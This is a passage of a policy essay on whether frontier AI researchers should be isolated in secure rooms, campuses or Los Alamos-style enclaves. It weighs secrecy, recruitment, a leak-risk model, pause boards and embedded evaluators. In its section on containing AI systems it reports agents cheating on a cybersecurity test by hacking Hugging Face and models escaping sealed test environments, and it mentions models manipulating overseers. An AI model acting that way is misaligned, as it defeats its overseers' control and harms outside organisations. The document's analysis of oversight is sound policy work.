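That would weaken the kind of bargaining power that Oppenheimer's recruits had, because a single employer with a legal monopoly would have less reason to make concessions.

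A purely American project might create a similar monopoly. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the president might be able to take control of the necessary computing resources under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest. This could amount to a ban on frontier training anywhere else, though experts dispute whether the law would allow it without approval from Congress or the courts.

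### Secrecy inside the project

Aschenbrenner calls for "rigid information siloing", and MAGIC's scientists would also work in separate compartments. Researchers under both proposals would therefore lose the open internal discussion that Los Alamos scientists got in return for their isolation. They would be more like the staff at Plant 221 in Qinghai.

Scientists at Los Alamos could discuss their work with more than their closest colleagues, but popular accounts can obscure this. AI Frontiers, for example, describes residents as forbidden to do so. Readers who rely on such an account may think a project with tight controls both inside and out would repeat a successful model.

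Hausenloy and colleagues also overstate how well the Manhattan Project kept its secrets. They argue that secrets can be kept, since the Army hid the nature of the project from 1942 to 1946 even though 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. The Army hid the bomb from most Americans, but not from Soviet intelligence.

Hastings-Woodhouse pays much more attention to how people inside a secret project could stop it from doing something dangerous. She takes no position on whether the United States should start one. She suggests that any member of the technical staff, however junior, could halt a training run if they suspected an extreme and imminent danger. A designated colleague would carry out the order and would avoid contact with the AI model so that it could not talk them out of it.

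Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The staff member might have to justify the decision in writing within an hour, and a board would make the final decision if nobody had settled the matter by then. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur could abuse the power to pause. The project could instead allow staff only to request a pause, but that might be too slow in an emergency.

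The board would consist of civilian technical experts, and Congress would give it binding authority. Developers would have to present a safety case before a model moved to a new stage, such as training or use inside the project. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Approval would require a supermajority of the board. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe, and auditors would check whether everyone followed the rules.

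Staff who disagreed with a decision could take it to a three-person panel, under a process modeled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear power. A representative could speak for them to keep them anonymous. Current law protects government contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove for a technology whose risks experts dispute. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

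These rules address problems that secrecy made worse in the weapons programs, such as the unexplained uranium hazard at Oak Ridge and the lack of supervision over A. Q. Khan. A protected way to complain and a board with its own access to the site would have given people in both places a better chance of correcting these problems.

Hastings-Woodhouse asks for less physical security. The data centers in her proposal would have no outside connection, so they could not have a remote off switch. A president who wanted to stop a training run would have to contact the designated person in the project. Researchers developing ways to verify international AI agreements could work outside the core project with less strict clearances. She does not specify whether the main research staff would work in sealed rooms or on a remote campus.

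### How far the proposals go

The clearest picture of frontier AI developers in something like a residential enclave comes from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in 2025 in which China gathers its AI developers in one guarded zone. The scenario can help people think through what might follow from such a move, but it is not evidence that China has made or planned one.

| Proposal | Where researchers would work | Controls outside the workplace | Closest arrangement |
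|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's SL5, as Nevo describes it | Small groups in sealed rooms, most staff elsewhere | Unclear | Secure rooms |
| *Situational Awareness* | All research staff in SCIFs | Constant monitoring, less freedom to leave | Secure rooms, with some of an enclave's controls |
| Harris and Harris | New sites far from cities | Monitoring of communications, review of phones and laptops | Secure campus, which could become residential |
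| Hausenloy and colleagues | One secure facility, or fewer than ten linked laboratories | Lifestyle monitoring, non-compete clauses | Secure campus |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unclear |
| *AI 2027* (fiction) | One guarded zone in China | Unclear | Residential enclave |

Researchers' freedom would depend on more than where they live. A researcher who lived in San Francisco but had to hand over her phone, ask permission to travel and stay out of the field after quitting might be less free than one who lived on a remote campus but could resign at any time.

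### What governments have done

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, backed the idea of a national AGI project, calling for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The Commission can only make recommendations, and the comparison does not by itself mean that researchers would have to live on a closed site.

Later federal programs have been much less drastic. The Genesis Mission, for example, uses Los Alamos and Sandia for scientific AI projects but does not isolate AI companies' frontier developers there.

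In September 2026, technology executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House in which they promised to police themselves. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The accord covers matters such as internal controls and outside auditors, but it leaves frontier development with the companies and does not isolate their staff.

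On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump had said he would model it on the Space Force, but it is a task force, not a branch of the military. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that it will not operate as an AI research laboratory. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists AI companies, consumers and religious organizations among the groups it will consult.

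The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due around the start of February 2027. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the charter also covers how the government learns about breaches and hacks and how it could respond better under its existing authorities. The task force could recommend secure sites, but its known assignments do not mention them.

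Clayton shares some of Aschenbrenner's concerns. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". After the task force's first meeting in October, he said commercial and state-sponsored espionage were realities that companies and the government had to guard against. According to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, the task force set up committees on reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement. A presidential science council will study the risks. As far as public reports show, by mid-October 2026 the U.S. government had not ordered any private company's AI researchers to work or live at a government site.

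Clayton illustrated the espionage problem with the recent arrest of an OpenAI employee. The FBI had charged the employee with hiding an audio recorder in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The charge is unproven, and Clayton did not say that a foreign government was involved. A SCIF's ban on personal electronics would have made the alleged method much harder. Moving OpenAI far from the city would have done little to prevent it, because the suspect was already an employee.

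## Whether an AI enclave could be staffed and kept secret

A secure site for frontier AI would have to recruit most of its staff from a few private companies, because nearly all the people who know how to build the most capable models now work there. Those companies pay far more than the weapons programs did, and they employ many people who would struggle to get a U.S. security clearance.

### How many people, and what they earn

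Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by September 30, 2026. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* takes these figures from the company's IPO filing that October. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*, which relays a Financial Times report based on two unnamed sources.

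Both totals include salespeople, lawyers and product engineers, so the number of researchers is smaller. In 2024, Aschenbrenner estimated that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets. The companies have grown a great deal since then, so more people probably have access now, unless the companies have restricted it.

A government project could perhaps match OpenAI's salaries. Inc. Russia puts base pay for OpenAI researchers at $245,000 to $685,000 a year, based on forms the company must file when it hires foreign specialists. Stock would be much harder to match. *OpenAI sets new record for highest employee pay in tech startup history* (Singh, 2025) cites a Wall Street Journal analysis that found OpenAI's stock awards average about $1.5 million per employee, about 34 times the average at 18 large technology companies in the year before they went public.

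OpenAI's London subsidiary, which does research for the American parent, had an average of 110 staff in 2025, who cost about £2.3 million each (Ingham, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, 2026). Share awards made up £167.8 million of the £258 million total. A few top researchers and engineers may pull the average up, according to *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026) in the Hungarian newspaper Világgazdaság.

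Stock also ties people to their employer. In June 2026, Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth about $98 billion more than it would cost to exercise them. Nearly half of that amount was in options that holders could not yet exercise, and employees who quit usually lose those. A government that wanted Anthropic's researchers would have to compensate them for the options they lost, or let them stay on the company's payroll and secure their workplace. But people who have already made a fortune can afford to take a job for reasons other than money.

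The number of these researchers born abroad is harder to establish. One anonymous senior researcher at a leading American laboratory gave Harris and Harris an estimate of "well over 50%" and said that a fairly high portion of the staff were Chinese nationals. AI Frontiers cites a count by the research group MacroPolo in which nearly half of the top fifth of AI researchers worldwide had taken their first degree in China. That count doesn't measure the Chinese share at any American company.

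Visa records don't settle the question either. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas* cites a count of 219 people approved to work at Anthropic on H-1B visas, the main American visa for specialists, between the 2021 and 2026 fiscal years. That is a small number compared with a staff of 5,300, but it excludes immigrants who hold other visas or have become permanent residents or citizens.

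Birthplace matters because a full US clearance normally goes only to citizens, and even a naturalized citizen may have parents in China. According to Harris and Harris, Chinese intelligence applies pressure through relatives, starting with small punishments, such as limiting a relative's medical care, and this can escalate to imprisonment. Even an entirely loyal researcher may be vulnerable to such pressure.

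Turning away foreign researchers also creates a security risk, because they can go and work for someone else. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional commission that American policies had helped China's recruitment drive by repelling foreign talent. He recommended visa programs to attract and keep foreign researchers. A secure project that excluded most of them would go against that advice.

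### Would they come?

Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, doubted that a remote site could attract the best people. He told AI Frontiers that if you tell top engineers to live in rural North Dakota, "they're going to go work at a startup". Harris and Harris are more hopeful. They think frontier researchers would put up with a lot of inconvenience because they see their work as "a calling rather than a job" and believe they are at a unique point in history.

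Neither side gives data, and both could be right about different people. The disagreement depends mainly on whether researchers could do comparable work at the startup. Harris and Harris think people would move "rather than be left behind", which assumes that the project is ahead of everyone else. If the government took over most of the computing power needed for frontier training, a startup could not compete, and a researcher with a calling could pursue it only at the project. If the project were just one more employer, Ball's prediction would be much more likely to come true.

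The evidence on motives is mixed. Meta offered some researchers and executives at rival companies hundreds of millions of dollars, and more than 20 people left OpenAI for Meta. Money clearly motivates some researchers, but most of OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees never got such an offer. During the Second World War, Oppenheimer recruited 15 of the 33 physicists he wanted, and found technicians harder to get than senior scientists. An AI site would also need network engineers, electricians and guards, who would probably feel less of a calling than the researchers.

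The losses add up quickly when some researchers can't be cleared and others refuse to move. Suppose a project wants 1,000 particular researchers. If the government can clear half of them and half of those agree to move, 250 remain. With 90 percent cleared and 80 percent of those agreeing to move, 720 remain.

If nobody had to move, the project would have 500 researchers on the pessimistic assumptions and 900 on the optimistic ones. The remote location would reduce those numbers by 250 and 180, respectively. The researchers with the best offers elsewhere would be the most likely to refuse to move, and clearance would exclude foreigners far more often than Americans. The project could hire replacements, but they would have less experience.

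A staff of 250 could be plenty to work on a single breakthrough, if Aschenbrenner is right that only dozens of people need to know its key details. It would probably be too few to run a whole frontier laboratory without a lot of help from AI systems.

### A method and a file

A large model's weights can take up terabytes. Engineers can limit how fast data leaves the building, log every copy, or disconnect the computers from outside networks. A thief has to defeat those measures and may leave traces.

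Someone who remembers a training method can explain it in conversation, without touching a computer. Harris and Harris give a hypothetical example in which an insight that takes ten minutes to explain cuts the cost of training a model from $10 billion to $1 billion. They estimate that three conceptually simple techniques made DeepSeek's training more than ten times as efficient. DeepSeek published those techniques, so nobody had to steal them, but they suggest that a valuable idea can be simple enough to explain quickly.

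Whoever hears the method still has to train a model with it, and may need many experiments to make it work. Lohn points out that designs alone are often not enough. A company with stolen blueprints for the most advanced chipmaking machines would still lack the decades of experience that engineers use to keep them running. Experience probably matters to some extent in AI training too, but Chinese companies already have strong teams, so a short conversation could still help them a lot.

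To keep a method secret, a government has to limit how many people know it, or control those people for as long as the method is valuable, including after they quit.

### Numbers against fences

The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know the secret. If each person has a chance *p* of leaking it in a given year, the chance that all *n* people keep it that year is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

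Suppose *p* is 0.2 percent, or one person in 500 each year. The chance of a leak within a year is then about 10 percent with 50 people and about 98 percent with 2,000. The table also covers the two staff sizes from the recruitment example and a risk per person one-tenth as high. All these numbers are illustrative.

| People who know the secret | Chance of a leak in a year if *p* is 0.2 percent | Chance of a leak in a year if *p* is 0.02 percent |
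|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 percent | 1 percent |
| 250 | 39 percent | 5 percent |
| 720 | 76 percent | 13 percent |
| 2,000 | 98 percent | 33 percent |

Nobody has measured *p* for AI researchers. Los Alamos had four known spies and about 8,200 residents at the end of 1945, or roughly 0.05 percent for the whole war. This is weak evidence that 0.2 percent a year is too high, because many of those residents were children or had no secrets to give, and the figure leaves out careless talk, undiscovered spies and people who took what they knew to a new employer.

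A fence reduces *p*, the risk that each person leaks the secret, while restricting access reduces *n*, the number of people who know it. To make a group of 2,000 as safe as a group of 50, a fence would have to reduce each person's risk by a factor of 40. No fence seems likely to do that for secrets people carry in their heads, particularly if they can leave the site to see friends or change jobs. Limiting a secret to the 50 people who need it seems much more achievable.

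The formula assumes that everyone has the same risk of leaking and that leaks are independent of one another. Real leaks often have a common cause. A skilled recruiter might approach a whole team, or managers might anger hundreds of people with one unpopular decision. If the average risk stays the same, this clustering makes a year without any leak more likely, but when leaks do happen, they tend to come several at a time.

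Compartmentalization also helps less than the comparison between 50 and 2,000 might suggest. Suppose a laboratory has 40 secrets and a different group of 50 people knows each one. Each secret then has about a 10 percent chance of leaking in a year, but the chance that at least one leaks is still 98 percent. A typical leak exposes one secret instead of 40, but researchers can discuss less with each other, a restriction that the scientists at Los Alamos had refused to accept.

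### What has changed since 1943

A physicist who turned down Oppenheimer's offer to work at Los Alamos could not build a bomb at a private company instead. Most of the alternatives were universities and other war laboratories, which did not offer anything like today's stock awards. The Army could also order drafted soldiers with technical training to Los Alamos. AI researchers today can choose among several rich companies, and the government has no draft to fill vacancies.

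More of the basic knowledge is also public. American physicists began to withhold results on nuclear fission before anyone knew how to build a bomb. AI companies became secretive much later in the development of their technology. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that until a couple of years earlier they had published nearly everything, including the basic recipe of training a particular kind of neural network on enormous amounts of text.

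A closed site could therefore protect only what researchers have discovered since then, or will discover. Lohn said in April 2026 that Chinese models had tended to be about half a year behind the leading American models. Some Chinese progress may come from copying, so better secrecy might lengthen the American lead, but competitors would still have the knowledge they already hold.

People at Los Alamos had to be near the explosives and the plutonium, but an AI researcher can run an experiment on machines hundreds of miles away. For this reason, Hausenloy and colleagues thought it unnecessary to bring everyone to one place. A government could put the machines behind a fence and leave most of the staff where they live, if engineers could secure the connection between them.

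AI companies also earn their money by letting millions of people use their models, whereas the public had no access to atomic bombs. Competitors can train a cheaper model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Researchers have also extracted parts of an OpenAI model by sending it queries. According to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers violating its terms of service, probably including other AI laboratories that trained models on Claude's answers.

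A secure project could stop this by not selling its best models, but then it would need another source of money. Anthropic had revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and has made about $900 billion in long-term commitments, mostly for computing. Keeping a model private can also make it more attractive to thieves. Lohn's example is Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that the company had not released to the public when he testified. He said China would have to steal Mythos to find out what it could do.

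Clearances failed to stop Fuchs in the 1940s and Snowden decades later. They have also created a new vulnerability, because investigators collect details about each person's finances, friends and family that a foreign intelligence service could use to decide whom to pressure and how. Hackers have already stolen about 22 million of the U.S. government's clearance files. Vetting thousands of AI researchers would add the same kind of information about them to the government's records.

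AI systems are also doing more of the work, which could reduce the number of people who have to be inside. In September 2026, Claude wrote 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code, by the company's count, and that summer the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. But the company's staff grew more than fivefold over roughly the same period, and lines of code are a poor measure of research. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's core business plan is to have AI improve itself. If that succeeds, a few dozen people directing AI systems might do what now takes hundreds, and the leak formula would give a much lower risk of exposure. Each remaining person would know more, however. Lohn also warns that organizations are writing down what used to exist only in employees' heads so that AI systems can use it, which gives hackers more to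 steal.

### What a government could build, and how soon

Secure rooms look achievable for the people who work directly with model weights or know the details of the most valuable methods. They could keep their homes, and probably their employers and stock, so the government would avoid most of the recruiting problem. Vetting might be the slowest step. AI Frontiers reports that a standard government background check can take months or even years, though staff could keep doing less sensitive work in the meantime. Harris and Harris thought that within 12 months, companies with government support could have prototypes of tools that make secure work less cumbersome. One to two years is a reasonable guess for getting a first group of perhaps 50 to 250 people into such rooms.

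That would not amount to SL5. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that protecting model weights from the most capable states would probably take many years, because it requires new hardware and differently designed data centers. Secure rooms for staff would help protect conversations and documents well before the machines were safe.

A secure campus far from a city would take longer to build. Harris and Harris give lead times of years for the essential infrastructure. The project would also lose everyone who refused to move. A government could lose fewer people by putting only the data center in a remote place and keeping the research offices near a city, but the offices would then be easier to spy on.

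A residential enclave is the least achievable of the three, mainly because it would be hard to staff. The Army chose Los Alamos in late 1942 and had scientists working there by the following spring. It could do so because the country was at war and the people it most wanted had no better place to do the work. Without a similar emergency or a ban on frontier AI work elsewhere, a government could build the houses within a few years and still not find enough of the right people willing to live there.

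## Arguments for and against isolating AI researchers

Even if a government could build an AI enclave and enough of the right researchers agreed to come, it would still have to decide whether the enclave was a good idea. Much of the debate is about broader measures, such as merging the companies' projects into one or cutting the computers off from the internet. Researchers could still live at home under either measure, so an argument for one of them is not by itself an argument for an enclave.

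A few people praise the closed town itself. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* credits the Army with building the secret cities and creating the conditions for scientific breakthroughs. But the cities also had money and talent, so the wartime record can't show how much isolation itself contributed.

### Time for safety work

Aschenbrenner's main argument is that protecting a lead leaves time to be careful. In *Situational Awareness*, he writes that a lead of one or two years over China would give the United States a reasonable margin to make superintelligence safe. With a lead of only one or two months, both countries would race and neither would have time for safety. He most fears a theft just as AI systems become able to do AI research by themselves. Even a country that had been far behind could then use the stolen model to build better ones, and the United States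 would lose its lead.

He doubts that companies can prevent this alone, partly because they compete with each other. Security that slows research could hurt a company that adopts it before its competitors do, even if the country would be better off if every company adopted it. A security expert told him that China could probably steal the model weights even after a private crash program, if it made the theft its top priority.

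A lead helps safety only if someone decides to use it for safety. Hadshar and Davidson argue in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that a project founded to beat China might find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial moment, even with a larger lead. China might also merge its own projects in response and catch up. The government could provide or require strong security at several companies without merging them.

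The argument for isolation is therefore much stronger for a project with a binding rule about when to stop than for one whose mandate is to finish first. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the leaders of any government project to keep the option of abandoning rapid AGI development if they can't do it safely. Isolating the researchers doesn't make those leaders any more likely to use that option.

### Keeping know-how from spreading

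MAGIC, the proposed international consortium, would have a stronger reason to control researchers as well as computers, because leaked methods would undermine its ban on large training runs elsewhere. If a leaked method made training ten times more efficient, a run at a tenth of the legal limit could produce a model that previously required a run at the limit.

Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit over time to keep up. They also point out that safety research can be dangerous to share, because a technique for getting the same ability out of a smaller model might make the largest models far more capable. They would therefore vet research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries.

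This argument depends on the ban. If the United States isolated its researchers while other countries kept training large models, secrecy might protect an American lead, but there would be no international regime to protect. Centralizing safety research could also slow it down, which would be a serious drawback for a project whose purpose is safety. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that many independent groups would probably make faster progress.

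### Containing the AI system

Unlike the bomb built at Los Alamos, an AI system might escape on its own. Aschenbrenner calls security the first line of defense against AI systems that don't do what their developers intend, and he wants developers to test such systems on machines with no outside connection.

Events in 2026 made this argument more persuasive. OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's Claude models also got out of test environments that should have been sealed, onto the internet, and into outside organizations' systems.

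Both incidents are good reasons to seal the computers better, but not to move the engineers, since where staff live doesn't affect whether a program can escape over a network. Controls on people would matter more if a model manipulated its overseers into helping it, a risk that Hastings-Woodhouse mentions. Isolated staff would have fewer ways to help a model from outside the site, but they would also have fewer outside friends to notice if something was wrong with them.

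### A target in the desert

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give the best-known warning against a closed national project in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They imagine the US government sending AI chips and top researchers to a "desert compound" visible by satellite. They argue that China would not wait, because it would fear that the project might give the United States lasting dominance or lose control of its AI.

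"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that rivals will start with espionage and covert sabotage, then move on to open cyberattacks and, in extreme cases, physical attacks on data centers. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Burying the data centers would not prevent sabotage, because construction would take three to five times as long and a rival could sabotage the site in the meantime. Forethought adds that a single project might provoke attacks earlier, before its security was ready. Such a project would probably be harder to steal from than one of several companies, but rivals would also have more reason to target it.

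Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. The Soviet Union reportedly considered a strike later that decade. Neither country attacked. These cases show that a rival's weapons program can tempt a government to attack, but they don't support a confident prediction that it would. Sabotaging an AI project might be more tempting, because training runs are already unpredictable and the damage could pass for an ordinary fault.

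Hendrycks and colleagues, like Harris and Harris, recommend putting large data centers far from cities. They object to the bid for dominance rather than to remote sites as such, and they want rivals to reassure each other through inspections. Inspections would require a closed enclave to admit some outsiders, and a suspicious rival might not believe what its inspectors saw. Israel, for example, hid an underground plutonium plant from American visitors to Dimona for years.

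### Who would be in charge

Hadshar and Davidson think centralizing AGI development is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power, though they are very uncertain. Competing companies have the expertise to recognize each other's malpractice and good reasons to expose it. If there were only one project, few people outside it would be qualified to check whether its leaders had secretly trained a model to be loyal to them. Formal checks and balances would help, but a sufficiently powerful project could ignore them.

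An enclave would make abuses harder to expose than centralization alone would. The experts most likely to notice an abuse would depend on the project for their homes as well as their jobs, and its security officers would control their contact with outsiders.

A national project would also exclude most of the world. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, calculates that an American project would leave 95.8 percent of the world's population without ownership or influence. Even Americans might have little say. Harry Truman, for example, was vice president but did not learn of the Manhattan Project until President Roosevelt died. Bostrom would rather have AGI developed by companies that people and governments around the world can invest in. The host government could still regulate these companies and vet their technical staff. He acknowledges that people in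 poor countries would have very little influence under his plan too.

Supporters of a government project can answer that power over AI is already concentrated, as Gibbons observes in her September 2026 critique of nuclear analogies. She compares the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, with the heads of AI companies, who can each release a model that might eventually harm millions.

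Her comparison is relevant to isolation because a closed government project would move these decisions from several chief executives to one president or director. Voters can remove a president, unlike a chief executive, but they can't judge decisions they never hear about.

Gibbons also describes a difference between the two technologies that weakens the case for an enclave. Much of the harm from AI would come from people misusing models after their public release, and isolating the people who built the models would not prevent that.

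The Manhattan Project framing is the most directly connected to isolation because it brings Los Alamos to mind, but officials use it loosely. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, for example, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to take more control of frontier AI whatever their critics say, because the security risks are real. He wants security measures that distribute some power as well as concentrating it. If he is right, who can monitor the state's involvement matters more than whether it gets involved.

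### Dissent and hidden accidents

Secrecy can hide an accident for decades, as it did with the Kyshtym explosion in the Soviet Union. It can also keep scientists from objecting together, as happened at Los Alamos, where Szilard's petition never circulated.

A defender of an enclave could reply that secret organizations can pass on bad news quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, a system the U.S. government set up in 1959 to carry urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. An AI project could use a similar system to report a dangerous model, but it would be little help if the leaders who received the warning ignored it or were themselves the problem.

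Companies that don't isolate their staff can have hidden accidents too. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, according to the state's attorney general, the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The allegation is unproven, but a state could bring it to court, which would be much harder with a classified federal project. Unlike an accident confined to a sealed site, the Hugging Face attack also had an outside victim who could report it.

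### Inspectors inside the fence

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company and examine its models and safety practices. An enclave could also admit such evaluators.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why external evaluators would need to be inside. Tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development.

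Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started to receive employee-like access. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. The table compares the two arrangements with the clearest public terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
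|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | Employees OpenAI has approved; Apollo can ask for others |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Anything outside the agreed scope, and some material OpenAI considers sensitive |
| Publishing | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can redact confidential evidence |

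The terms for METR come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The terms for Apollo come mainly from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's program but says it falls short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read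 the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Both programs are voluntary, and the companies choose their evaluators. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, also runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have significant business ties of this kind.

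Even these limited programs have run into conflict over secrecy. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. One source told Reuters that the information a company wants to protect can also be relevant to judging a model's risks. The conflict would be sharper in an enclave, which would exist largely to protect that kind of information.

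A government could give inspectors clearances and let them see everything, including the model architecture that Anthropic keeps from METR. It could prosecute them if they published classified details. Because these inspectors could tell the public less than METR can, they would need to report to a body with the power to act, such as the binding board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes.

Inspectors like these could greatly reduce the risk of hidden accidents, as the visitor from Los Alamos did at Oak Ridge. A team with permanent offices would also be harder to fool than the Americans who toured Dimona for a day at a time.

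Inspectors would do much less to help researchers dissent. OpenAI's assessors are examining how its models behave and whether its safeguards work, not whether employees think the company should be building the models. A researcher in an enclave who concluded that the models should not be built would need a way to say so in public, which an inspector could not provide.

### The people inside

A researcher who joins an enclave when she could do similar work elsewhere has made a free choice, even if the rules are strict. If the government has banned or taken over all other frontier work, refusing means giving up her field. Supporters could reply that nobody has a right to build superintelligence, and that soldiers and intelligence officers already accept unusual limits for public safety. That is a reasonable defense of strict rules at work, but it is harder to apply to a researcher's spouse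 and children, who would live under the same controls without having taken the job.

Leaving the families outside would avoid this but would separate them from the researcher. Secure rooms in an ordinary city would avoid both problems.

The right to quit matters most, because it lets people leave if the other rules are worse than they expected. A permanent ban on leaving would also be hard to justify on security grounds, since technical secrets lose value as competitors catch up. The government could instead pay people who quit to stay out of competing work for a fixed period. A waiting period did not stop the Soviet Union's German specialists from talking. It might work better in AI if methods go out of date within a year or two, though nobody seems to have measured how quickly they do.

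Researchers of Chinese origin would probably face the most suspicion. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a large fraction of the top researchers at their imagined compound would "necessarily" be Chinese nationals. If a project had 400 researchers of Chinese origin and 2 percent of them leaked something in a given year, eight people would leak and 392 would not. The 2 percent rate is chosen to favor suspicion, at ten times the higher rate in the earlier illustration, but treating the whole group as suspects would still be wrong about 98 percent of its members.

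Screening by country of birth would miss people like George Koval, the Soviet agent at Oak Ridge, who was born in Iowa. Researchers with family in China could find an accusation of spying hard to disprove, as did people at the Qinghai base who had worked with Soviet advisers. Anyone who lost a clearance over such an accusation might also lose their job, their family's house and their children's place at school.

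### Facts and values

Better evidence could settle some of these disagreements, at least in part.

| Question of fact | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Would a project use its lead for safety? | Whether it has binding rules for stopping, and whether leading companies slow down when they are ahead |
| Would China attack the project or speed up its own? | How China responds as American companies tighten their security |
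| Would an enclave leak less than secure rooms? | Leaks from companies that adopt secure rooms, compared with those that don't |
| Would inspectors find hidden problems? | The reports by METR and Apollo, including what they say they could not check |

People who agreed on the effects of an enclave could still disagree about whether to create one. Forethought asks whether it would be better for the United States to have a higher chance of beating China and a higher chance of becoming a dictatorship, or a lower chance of both. Estimates of the two risks would help, but people would still have to judge how bad losing to China would be compared with a dictatorship in the United States.

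People also differ in how much risk they would accept. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that Arthur Compton, a senior Manhattan Project physicist, would tolerate no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a more than 10 percent chance of losing control rather than fall behind a rival.

People also disagree about consent. Some think a well-informed volunteer should be free to sign away the right to quit for several years, and others think no employer should be allowed to ask for that. They could disagree about this even if they all expected the enclave to keep its secrets.
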